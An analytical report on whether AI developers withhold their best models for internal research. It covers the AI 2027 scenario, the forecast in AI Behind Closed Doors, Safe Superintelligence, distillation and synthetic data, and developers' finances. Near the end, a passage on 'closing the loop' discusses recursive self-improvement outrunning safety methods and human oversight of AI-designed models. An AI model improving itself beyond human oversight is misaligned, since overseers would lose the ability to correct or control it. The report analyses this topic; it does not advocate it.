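*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional developer called OpenBrain. OpenBrain finishes a model called Agent-2 in January 2027 and keeps it from the public. The company cites the danger, but its real reason is to concentrate on its own research. It finishes Agent-3 in March and sells a smaller, cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, in July. By September it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person.

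In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini about four months after Agent-3. That delay is similar to the three and a half months between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. But OpenBrain's models improve much more during the delay, because Agent-3 makes algorithmic progress four times as fast. If software supplies half of overall progress and the rest continues at its old speed, models improve 2.5 times as fast, so four months bring ten months of ordinary progress. The speed-up keeps growing after that. Someone watching for long delays could therefore miss the situation in this scenario.

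The scenario's account of why a company withholds its model fits the record less well. Anthropic also withheld a model, citing danger, but two months after announcing the restriction it put an equally capable one on general sale. That model had the same weights as the version for trusted partners. OpenAI paused training that OpenBrain would have kept running. However, these decisions date from 2026, and the scenario's decisive ones come in 2027, when the model is much more useful for research and the company has more to gain from keeping it.

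The safety group Apollo Research made a broader forecast in the same month. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected a growing number of AI systems, especially the most advanced, to run only inside the companies that built them, "possibly for the entirety of their service period". They argue that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company that can automate their work pulls further ahead of competitors and may then "taper down" what it offers to outsiders.

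The strongest models do appear inside the companies first, as forecast, but the predicted tapering has not happened. Between June and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sold Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra, each among the strongest models anyone had offered, and OpenAI's customers had been getting a growing share of its chips. Mythos Preview fits the forecast only in part, because outside partners had access from April, and Stix and colleagues count a deployment as internal only if nobody outside the developer can use the model. The deactivated prototype fits the forecast exactly, and the October mathematics model may too.

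Two or three such models are weak evidence of a trend, but the absence of tapering isn't much evidence against the forecast either. The incentive Stix and colleagues describe becomes strong when AI can replace researchers, and METR found in October that Anthropic's models could not yet contribute that much on their own. The forecast can be tested more fairly once a developer has a model that can replace researchers.

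### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024, planning to make a safe superintelligence its first product. He told Bloomberg that the company would "not do anything else up until then", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. Selling nothing until then would shield SSI from the pressures of running a product business.

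Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has kept to this so far. By November 25, 2026, it had released no model, product or research paper, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch. A launch was rumored in August, after an investor in SSI wrote that he had received access to the most important model release of the year. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) both reported that a model from SSI might be close, but none appeared. FutureSearch gives a 3 percent chance that SSI will publish or announce anything before the end of 2026, and a 40 percent chance that it will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

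SSI may have softened its plan a little. According to FutureSearch, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release. But when the chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, their joint announcement still described a company with "one goal and one product" (NVIDIA, 2026).

SSI's funding shows that investors will pay for research at a company with no sales, at least on a modest scale. FutureSearch counts about $8 billion in funding, including $5 billion from Nvidia, although the companies did not disclose the size of Nvidia's investment, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Anthropic spent more than $8 billion on chips and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Nvidia deal will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold, which suggests that SSI had far less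 than the frontier developers.

Outsiders can't tell whether SSI's approach works. Its release gap could be enormous, or it could be zero because the company has no strong model to release, and its revenue would look the same in both cases. Nvidia says it invested after "rare access" to the research, which is some evidence that SSI has something promising, though the evidence is weaker because Nvidia also supplies the chips.

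## How unreleased models train the products that are sold

Safe Superintelligence earns nothing while it keeps its work private, but a developer can make money from its best model without releasing it, by using it to help train a smaller, cheaper model and selling that one instead. The usual method is distillation, in which the larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student.

A company may keep a very large model unreleased because of its cost rather than to keep it secret. The model may be worth running for a few thousand researchers but far too expensive to run for hundreds of millions of customers.

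### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the model learns from real text to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The text shows which of perhaps 100,000 tokens was correct but gives no information about the others. A teacher model supplies probabilities for all of them, so the student model also learns which wrong answers were nearly right.

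Trained models are often so confident that nearly all the probability goes to one token, and the rest of the list hardly affects the student. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues dealt with this in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by dividing every score by a number T, the temperature, before converting the scores to probabilities:

p_k(T) = exp(s_k/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

Here s_k is the score of token k. Suppose the text so far is "The doctor picked up the" and only three tokens can come next.

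| Next token | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| phone | 8 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| chart | 5 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| scalpel | 2 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The higher temperature adds no information. It makes the differences among the unlikely tokens large enough for the student to learn from. Training then adjusts the student to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

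Loss = α × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − α) × H(actual token, student at 1)

H(p, q) = −Σ p_k log q_k is the cross-entropy, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. The first term trains the student to match the teacher's softened probabilities and the second trains it to match the real text, with α setting the balance. Softening reduces the first term's effect on the student to about 1/T² of its original strength, or a ninth at T = 3, and the factor T² offsets this. The second term helps because a small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and it is better for its errors to be in the direction of the real text. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016) uses the same two terms to train small models that detect pedestrians in images.

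This method needs the teacher model's scores. The developer has these scores, but a rival that can only buy the model's written answers mostly lacks them. A company can therefore copy its own model more thoroughly than its competitors can.

The student also copies the teacher's mistakes, and the second term corrects them only where the real text is right. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found in image classification that larger, more accurate teachers often didn't produce better students, because the small students could not mimic them. A developer with a very large internal model may have to use it to teach a medium-sized model first, then use that model to teach the small one.

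### Learning from answers and attempts

The teacher can also write answers, which the student learns to reproduce token by token. Anyone who can use the teacher can train a student this way.

The student then trains only on situations that come up in the teacher's own work, so it gets little practice at continuing after a mistake halfway through a long task. If it has a 1 percent chance of leaving the teacher's path at each step, it stays on the path through a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time.

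Training on the student's own attempts addresses this weakness. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. A simple version of the loss is the average of log(q/p), where q is the student's probability for a token it wrote and p is the teacher's. A token adds nothing to the sum if the two probabilities are equal, but it adds log 10, or about 2.3, if the student gave it 60 percent and the teacher would have given it 6 percent. Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 Technical Report found that this method beat reinforcement learning for a small model, with about a tenth of the computing time.

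The teacher can instead give each attempt a single grade, and the student learns to repeat what earned high grades. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, notes that developers using this kind of reinforcement learning may generate from a few to hundreds of attempts per question, which takes a lot of compute. The method also fails when the student is too weak. If the student solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, 98 percent of 16-attempt batches will contain no success to reinforce. A student trained on a teacher's grades for long enough may also learn to write what the teacher overrates.

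### Making training data with a model

Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote, solved, filtered or graded. The teacher's written answers are one example, but developers usually check them before use. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, a SemiAnalysis report, describe how this works for code:

1. A model receives some programming topics and writes problems about them.
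2. It writes several solutions to each problem.
3. A computer runs the solutions against tests.
4. The developer discards the failures and trains on the rest.

Much of the computing power goes into answers that the developer throws away, but some failed answers can be fixed. When Meta asked its Llama model to revise incorrect solutions, the model corrected 20 percent of them on the second try. Meta also had code translated from Python into PHP, which has less public code to learn from, and kept the translations that ran correctly.

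Filtering can make the data better than the teacher's usual work. Even if a teacher solves a hard problem only one time in five, every solution that passes reliable tests is correct. A student trained on these solutions may succeed more often than the teacher did on a first try. A model can help train a successor stronger than itself in the same way, so the same methods serve both the research loop and the products.

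The quality of the training data depends heavily on the checker. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right and the check catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, 20 wrong answers remain, or about 2 percent of the final data. No test can check an essay or a piece of advice, so another model has to judge it. If that judge shares the teacher's misconceptions and catches only 30 percent of the wrong answers, 140 remain and the error rate is 15 percent. Patel and colleagues stress that a better judge produces better data, which gives a developer another use for a strong model it doesn't sell.

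Synthetic data can also lose variety. If a teacher uses an unusual but valid approach once in 10,000 answers on average, a set of 10,000 answers will leave it out 37 percent of the time. The student may then never use it, and neither will models that learn from the student. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive models on their predecessors' output, and the rare material disappeared first. Developers can reduce the loss by mixing in text written by people. A strict filter can increase the loss, because it removes every answer to the hardest problems, which the teacher never solves.

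Some evidence suggests that model-written data was an imperfect substitute for human work in 2024. Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* estimates, partly from rumors, that for one Llama model Meta spent at least $10 million to $20 million on human judgments of which answers were better. Nvidia instead used large amounts of model-written data for its Nemotron model, which few people considered as good as the Llama model.

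### What a teacher costs and earns

Suppose a teacher model costs $400 million to train, roughly what Epoch AI's chip estimates imply for GPT-4.5, and 10 cents to answer an average query. A student model can answer for 1 cent. The teacher generates 100 million practice answers for $10 million, and the rest of the student's training costs $30 million. Customers pay 3 cents a query. All of these figures except the first are invented.

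At that price the company would lose 7 cents on every query the teacher answered, but it makes 2 cents on every query the student answers. The number of queries needed to recover the costs is

N = (teacher's training + practice answers + student's training) / (price − student's cost per query)

which is $440 million divided by 2 cents, or 22 billion queries. A product with 200 million queries a day would get there in 110 days.

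This calculation credits the teacher with all the student's earnings. If the company could have trained a weaker student without the teacher for $30 million and sold its answers for 2 cents each, the teacher adds only 1 cent per query. But if the company needed the teacher for its own research anyway, only the practice answers are an extra cost of the product.

| What the product has to pay back | Cost | Gain per query | Queries | Time |
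|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, practice answers and student | $440 million | 2 cents | 22 billion | 110 days |
| Teacher and practice answers, compared with a student trained alone | $410 million | 1 cent | 41 billion | 205 days |
| Practice answers only | $10 million | 1 cent | 1 billion | 5 days |

The last row is the one relevant to internal use. Once a developer has a strong research model, turning some of its ability into a product costs very little. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $10 million on chips and related infrastructure about every two hours.

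Whether a teacher is too expensive to sell depends on what customers will pay. When chips are limited, a teacher that uses ten times as much computing power per query as the model it trains must sell for more than ten times the price to earn more per chip, or more than 30 cents in this example. Some customers pay far more for the strongest model, so a developer may sell both. OpenAI charges five times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-6.1 Sol.

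The arrangement also complicates estimates of what a model cost to build. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote data for it. In its example, the small model cost $40 million without the larger model's compute and $440 million with it.

### Known and alleged teachers

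The clearest account of an unreleased teacher model is Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025). In it, Meta announced two models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick, and credited their quality partly to distillation from a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters (learned numbers) for each token, while the smaller models each used 17 billion, so running Behemoth took about 17 times as much arithmetic per token.

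Running a teacher of that size adds a lot of computation to the student's training. As a rule of thumb, running a model on one token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter in use, and training it on one token takes six. Running Behemoth on a text therefore takes more than five times as much arithmetic as training Maverick on the same text. Meta avoided most of this extra computation through codistillation. Behemoth already had to process the text for its own training, and that processing also produced most of the targets for Maverick. Meta needed extra Behemoth runs only for text added for Maverick's training. Meta's loss function also changed the balance between Behemoth's probabilities and the real text as training went on.

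Codistillation lets a company release a product before its teacher model is finished, as Meta did with Maverick, so customers don't have to wait long even if the teacher is withheld. Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" from Behemoth, but the announcement gives no scores for a Maverick trained without it. According to *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes on a personal website, Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. An unreleased model can therefore help train a released one, but in this case Meta wasn't withholding a model far better than anything for sale.

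Google has used distillation for years. According to its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, the cheaper Flash model learned from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and according to its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, models of Flash size and smaller were trained the same way. To save storage, Google kept only some of the larger model's probabilities for each token. But Google also sold Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Flash gave customers a cheaper option rather than indirect access to an unreleased model.

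DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the best comparison of training with and without a teacher model. In January 2025 it trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1, the teacher. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 percent on a difficult American mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning and without the teacher's examples, that model scored 47 percent. This is strong evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that developers keep their teacher models unreleased, because DeepSeek released R1 as well.

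The example that would best fit the internal-use scenario is an unconfirmed press claim. In December 2024, Patel and colleagues reported in SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and found that it performed well, but kept it internal. Anthropic supposedly used the model to write synthetic data and grade answers for an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost customers far less to use. The argument was that Anthropic had little commercial reason to sell the expensive model if the cheaper one could gain most of the improvement. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* repeated the story but quoted the SemiAnalysis report, so it adds no independent support.

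Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted the claim a month later in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls, writing that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He dated the training to nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the original June 2024 version better than the October update that the SemiAnalysis report was about, so his denial may not cover the update. But the denial was direct, Amodei would know, and the report named no source for its claim, so it would be unwise to rely much on the Claude 3.5 Opus example.

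### OpenAI's cheaper models and the fall in prices

OpenAI's recent releases look like a large model and smaller ones trained from it, but the company's public statements don't establish that. On September 22, 2026, about three weeks after announcing Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and the still cheaper GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained them with "similar methods" to Astra. That could mean OpenAI distilled them from Astra, or that it used the same training recipe at a smaller size. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not disclose its training data or methods for the previous generation, GPT-5.6.

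OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the reason was safety. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that nearly matched Astra. Using Astra to train Sol would explain Sol's sudden improvement, but so would applying an improved training method to both models, so the timing is only weak evidence that Astra was used to train Sol.

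A strong model can also help build a cheaper one by doing an engineer's work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, given a short prompt, found training settings, selected chips and ran the script for the final stage of Luna's training. An OpenAI employee later qualified the account. Luna did not necessarily learn from Sol's answers.

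Whatever the method, the price of a given level of ability fell quickly. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) measured each model's cost per task on the Intelligence Index, the testing company's combined benchmark score. The token prices in the table are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* and Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

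| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per task | Index score compared with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $1.99 | 6 points lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.26 | — |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.05 | 5 points lower |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.72 | 1 point lower |

On coding tasks, one setting of GPT-6.1 Sol scored a point above Astra at less than 15 percent of the cost. The largest cost difference was in OpenAI's own test of factual accuracy, where GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost. That test covers only conversations in which users had reported mistakes, so the ratio probably doesn't hold for harder work.

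Prices can fall this fast without an unreleased model training the cheaper one. Franzen reports that OpenAI credited the September cuts to more efficient ways of running the models and reusing text they have already processed. Better training can also make a small model as good as a large one. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let developers cut the compute used in the main stage of training roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks.

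Falling prices can reduce what a developer gives up by withholding a flagship. Astra had been available outside OpenAI for less than four weeks when a model almost as good appeared at under a quarter of the cost per task. If a developer can always release a cheaper model that is nearly as good that soon, it can sell the flagship at a high price for perhaps only a month, and it might decide that keeping the flagship for research is worth losing those sales.

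### Earning money from a model nobody can buy

Distillation makes the strong version of the scenario harder to believe, because it removes much of the conflict between research and revenue. A developer can keep its best model private and still earn income by selling a student model trained on its outputs. If the student needs a tenth of the computing power, it can serve the same customers with a tenth of the chips, and the rest can go to research.

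The strong version requires a company to turn down even the money from selling student models. It might do so if research were so valuable that it could not spare any chips, or if it feared what customers would do with the student. It might also worry about copying, since Patel and colleagues attribute much of the fast progress of Chinese and open-model developers to training on GPT-4's answers. But a rival that can copy only the student learns from a weaker model than the teacher, so selling the student gives away less than selling the teacher would.

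The middle version fits these methods well. How far the best model stays ahead of the products depends on what the student can learn and what the company chooses to teach it. A developer could train a student on customer service and everyday programming but leave out examples that would help a competitor design its next training run. The product might then come close to the teacher on most benchmarks and still be much worse at AI research. None of the documented cases shows this. Google and DeepSeek released their teachers, and Meta's was a disappointment.

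A developer with fast-growing sales could therefore still have a much stronger model that it never sells. Large revenue is good evidence against the strong version, but it is weak evidence that customers have the best model, because some of the revenue may come from products that an unreleased model helped train.

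## Whether research can be paid for without selling the best models

In the strong version of the internal-use scenario, a developer has almost no income from sales, so somebody else has to pay for the chips. Over any period, a developer's money has to satisfy

cash in hand + new capital + revenue ≥ research + serving customers + unused compute under contract

New capital is the money investors and lenders put in. The last term is included because developers sign contracts for chips years ahead and may have to pay for capacity they never use. If a developer stops selling, its revenue falls to zero and it saves only the cost of serving customers.

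### The accounts

Anthropic's accounts are the most complete, because it had to publish them before it could sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact figures from the amended filing. Revenue was $16.956 billion between July and September, up from $11.555 billion in the previous quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operating expenses grew faster than revenue, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter. As a result, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

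Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15 percent, which implies other costs of about $14.4 billion for the quarter. Almost $10 billion of that was compute, up from the second-quarter figure of $5.6 billion reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

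The much larger losses in some headlines don't matter for this budget. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the net loss for the first nine months of the year at $104 billion, but $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and when the notes rose in value it had to record a loss, though no cash left the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, so Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money.

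OpenAI has published no comparable filing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The figures below for Anthropic in 2025 and for the two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 come from Epoch AI.

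| Developer and period | Revenue | Costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | 9% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | 17% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 109% |
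| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

In 2025 all four companies relied on investors for more than half of their spending, and Z.ai operated with almost no sales. So investors will pay for research well before customers do. It is harder to tell from these figures whether investors would fund a company that had no plans to sell, since OpenAI and Anthropic were growing very fast.

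### How long Anthropic could go without sales

Anthropic had $146.6 billion available on September 30, according to Nolan. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the sale would raise about $79.4 billion, with another $26 billion from seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia. Together, these amounts come to roughly $252 billion. That total is a little high because the September figure includes a credit line that a company without revenue might not be able to use.

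Anthropic probably spends around $9 billion a quarter on research, or $36 billion a year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about 27 percent of the $8.9 billion compute bill in the company's filing, or about 20 percent of the total if research compute alone cost $9.7 billion, a separate figure Kahn gives. If serving customers took the same share of compute spending in the third quarter, between $7 billion and $8 billion would be left for research compute. The estimate assumes that research staff cost the remaining $1 billion to $2 billion.

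If M is the money available and a is yearly spending at the start, level spending lasts M/a years. If spending instead grows steadily by a factor of g each year, the money lasts

T = ln(1 + M × ln(g)/a) / ln(g)

The table compares constant spending with spending that triples every year (g = 3). In the $58 billion rows, the company keeps all of its present costs, as it would if it used the chips that now serve customers for research and laid nobody off.

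| Spending at the start | Money available | Level spending | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 billion a year | $147 billion (before the share sale) | 4.1 years | 1.5 years |
| $36 billion a year | $252 billion (after it) | 7.0 years | 2.0 years |
| $58 billion a year | $147 billion | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| $58 billion a year | $252 billion | 4.3 years | 1.6 years |

If Anthropic kept its research spending constant, it could go without selling anything until 2033. But OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, so a developer that kept its research budget constant would soon fall behind. If Anthropic's research spending tripled each year, the money from one of the largest share sales in history would let it go without sales for about five extra months.

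Anthropic's contracts don't really allow level spending anyway. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes the latest totals from a November 10 amendment. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the payments after the first year are spread evenly through the end of 2030, they average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's $252 billion would then run out in the spring of 2029, even if it paid no staff.

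It could stretch the money by renting chips to other companies, as xAI does, but its own researchers would then have fewer.

### The case that developers must sell

These commitments are the most concrete reason to sell. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that Anthropic's purchase commitments alone had reached about $314 billion by September 2026, nearly six times the $55 billion of nine months earlier. Leases make up most of its other commitments. Customers have promised Anthropic much less. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales, less than its revenue in the following three months. It told investors that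 it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. Such a plan allows for a year or two of weak demand, but not for a decision to stop selling.

Sales can also pay for more research than they displace. In the first half of 2026, every dollar Anthropic spent on compute for customers brought in more than $5. A chip serving customers therefore earned enough to rent several more, some of which could go to researchers. The researchers have one less chip at first, but a year later they may have more than if the company had sold nothing.

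Deutscher notes that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and buying on shorter notice proved expensive in the third quarter. So revenue takes a year or more to become cheap research compute. A developer that expected the decisive progress within the next year would have much less reason to care about sales, since most of the chips bought with that revenue would arrive too late.

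*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's products brought in about $6 billion during the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model. Running them cost about $4 billion in compute, and staff, marketing and administration took most of the rest. After Microsoft's share, probably about 20 percent of revenue, OpenAI lost money on its customers before paying for any research. On these numbers, investors were funding essentially all of OpenAI's research, and the company could have stopped selling for those four months without making its cash position worse.

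GPT-5 also shows how quickly a model loses its value. Even if all $2 billion left after compute counts toward research, GPT-5 earned back only $0.5 billion a month. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, so GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn that back. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare such models to infrastructure that wears out fast. Unless a developer has a long lead over its rivals, it can't hold a model back for half a year and expect to sell it at the original price.

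Besides paying, users show a developer where its model fails, and the developer can train on some of their conversations. OpenAI apparently valued its users highly, because around $4 billion of its compute in 2025 went to people who paid nothing. Moving that compute to research would have increased OpenAI's research compute by about half without losing any subscription revenue. But the company also wanted future customers, so the $4 billion doesn't measure what the data was worth. For AI research in particular, the best source of data may be a developer's own staff, because they use the model on exactly the work the company wants to automate and can explain why an answer was wrong.

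Lenders are another group who expect a developer to sell. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. For the chips, the arrangement works like this:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors in about 16 stages.
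2. It buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps design the chips, takes over the lease or arranges a sale. It then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom supports. They wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't support, partly because that debt is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centers, and Google covers some of the risk that the tenant stops paying rent.

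Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence is good, since much of the money came before Anthropic's revenue took off. This timing also suggests that a developer can get chips well before it has the sales to pay for them. But the lenders provided the money in return for a promise of five years of payments. A developer that never sold anything could keep such a promise only with other investors' money, and Broadcom would have been foolish to guarantee that developer's payments.

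### The case that someone else could pay

Some developers belong to companies that can fund research from other businesses. Google can use money from search advertising, and Meta can use money from social media. Meta has already paid for models that earn nothing directly, such as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, which it let anyone download. Shareholders may still object to rising costs, but the research division doesn't have to find a customer for each model. These companies are therefore the most likely private developers to go a long time without selling their models. They can also make money from a model unusually easily by putting it in products that billions of people already use.

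An independent developer would have to persuade investors to pay for expected capability, as they already do to some extent. At $83 a share, the market valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue and the 15 percent margin stayed the same, operating profits would take almost 150 years to add up to that price. Buyers must therefore be paying for what they expect Anthropic to achieve, and most of them presumably expect it to lead to sales. The founders of Safe Superintelligence, however, have found investors willing to wait for a first product.

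Public shareholders couldn't easily force Anthropic to sell its best models. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect the majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its mission and the people it affects against its shareholders' financial interests. The founders could therefore withhold a model and keep their jobs. But they would find it harder to raise the next $100 billion, because investors who disliked the decision could sell their shares or decline to buy more.

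The need for new money grows quickly. A developer that started at $36 billion a year and tripled its spending each year would be spending $324 billion a year after two years, about three times what Anthropic raised in November. It would need to raise such sums every year, regardless of market conditions. Oreskovic notes that the share sale came at an uncertain time for the AI boom, after a change of leadership at Nvidia and a growing backlash against data centers.

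Governments have the most money to spend. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on its military, and under 4 percent of that would pay for Anthropic's present research. If the cost of that research tripled each year for two years, it would reach nearly a third of the military budget, and it is hard to imagine the government spending that much outside a national emergency. A government might also have little interest in selling the models. If it wanted a military advantage, it could treat secrecy as part of what it was paying for, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of superpowers hoarding technology.

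### "Closing the loop" as a business strategy

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that using AI to build better AI is a business strategy. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that the core plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That makes research more than a cost of staying in business, and it suggests that Anthropic would protect research if it had to choose between research and the rest of its business.

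Still, the claim supports the middle version better than the strong one. Anthropic fears losing its business to rivals, so it wants the loop partly to keep selling. A prospectus also has to warn investors of risks, and lawyers tend to include every one they can think of. The statement that Anthropic will lose without the loop is therefore weaker evidence of what its managers believe than it would be in an internal memo.

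The November amendment added some limits. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic as warning that its models could improve faster than its methods for keeping them safe, and as admitting that it was slow to notice a large acceleration in the past. Anthropic wrote that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight. Deutscher adds that Anthropic was considering requiring human approval for some research tasks that its models now do automatically. Such rules would slow the self-improvement loop and reduce what the company gains from keeping a model to itself.

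IT之家 also gives the skeptical view that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that the talk of self-improving models may be a sales pitch. Even if it is, the plan evidently didn't scare investors away, since Anthropic sold the shares above its original price range of $70 to $78. It's impossible to tell how many of them were paying for the prospect of self-improving models and how many for the revenue growth.

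### Research or broad automation

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, made an argument that would give developers a strong reason to sell their best models. Research is a small part of the economy. American spending on research and development is about 3.5 percent of GDP, while employees' pay is more than half. Erdil and Barnett also argued that research jobs involve many kinds of work besides abstract reasoning. An AI that could take over a whole research job could probably take over many other jobs, so its owner would have something extremely valuable to sell before research was fully automated.

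Anthropic's revenue is good evidence for part of this argument. It grew twelvefold in a year, mostly because businesses wanted AI for their own work, and it now covers nearly all of the company's costs. The second half of the argument looks weaker for AI research than for research in general. AI research consists largely of code and experiments that a computer can run, and by Anthropic's own estimate Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026. The wider economy is far behind in automation. Even at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is well under 1 percent of what American employers pay their staff. Research at an AI company may be among the first work to be automated, even if most of the money eventually comes from elsewhere.

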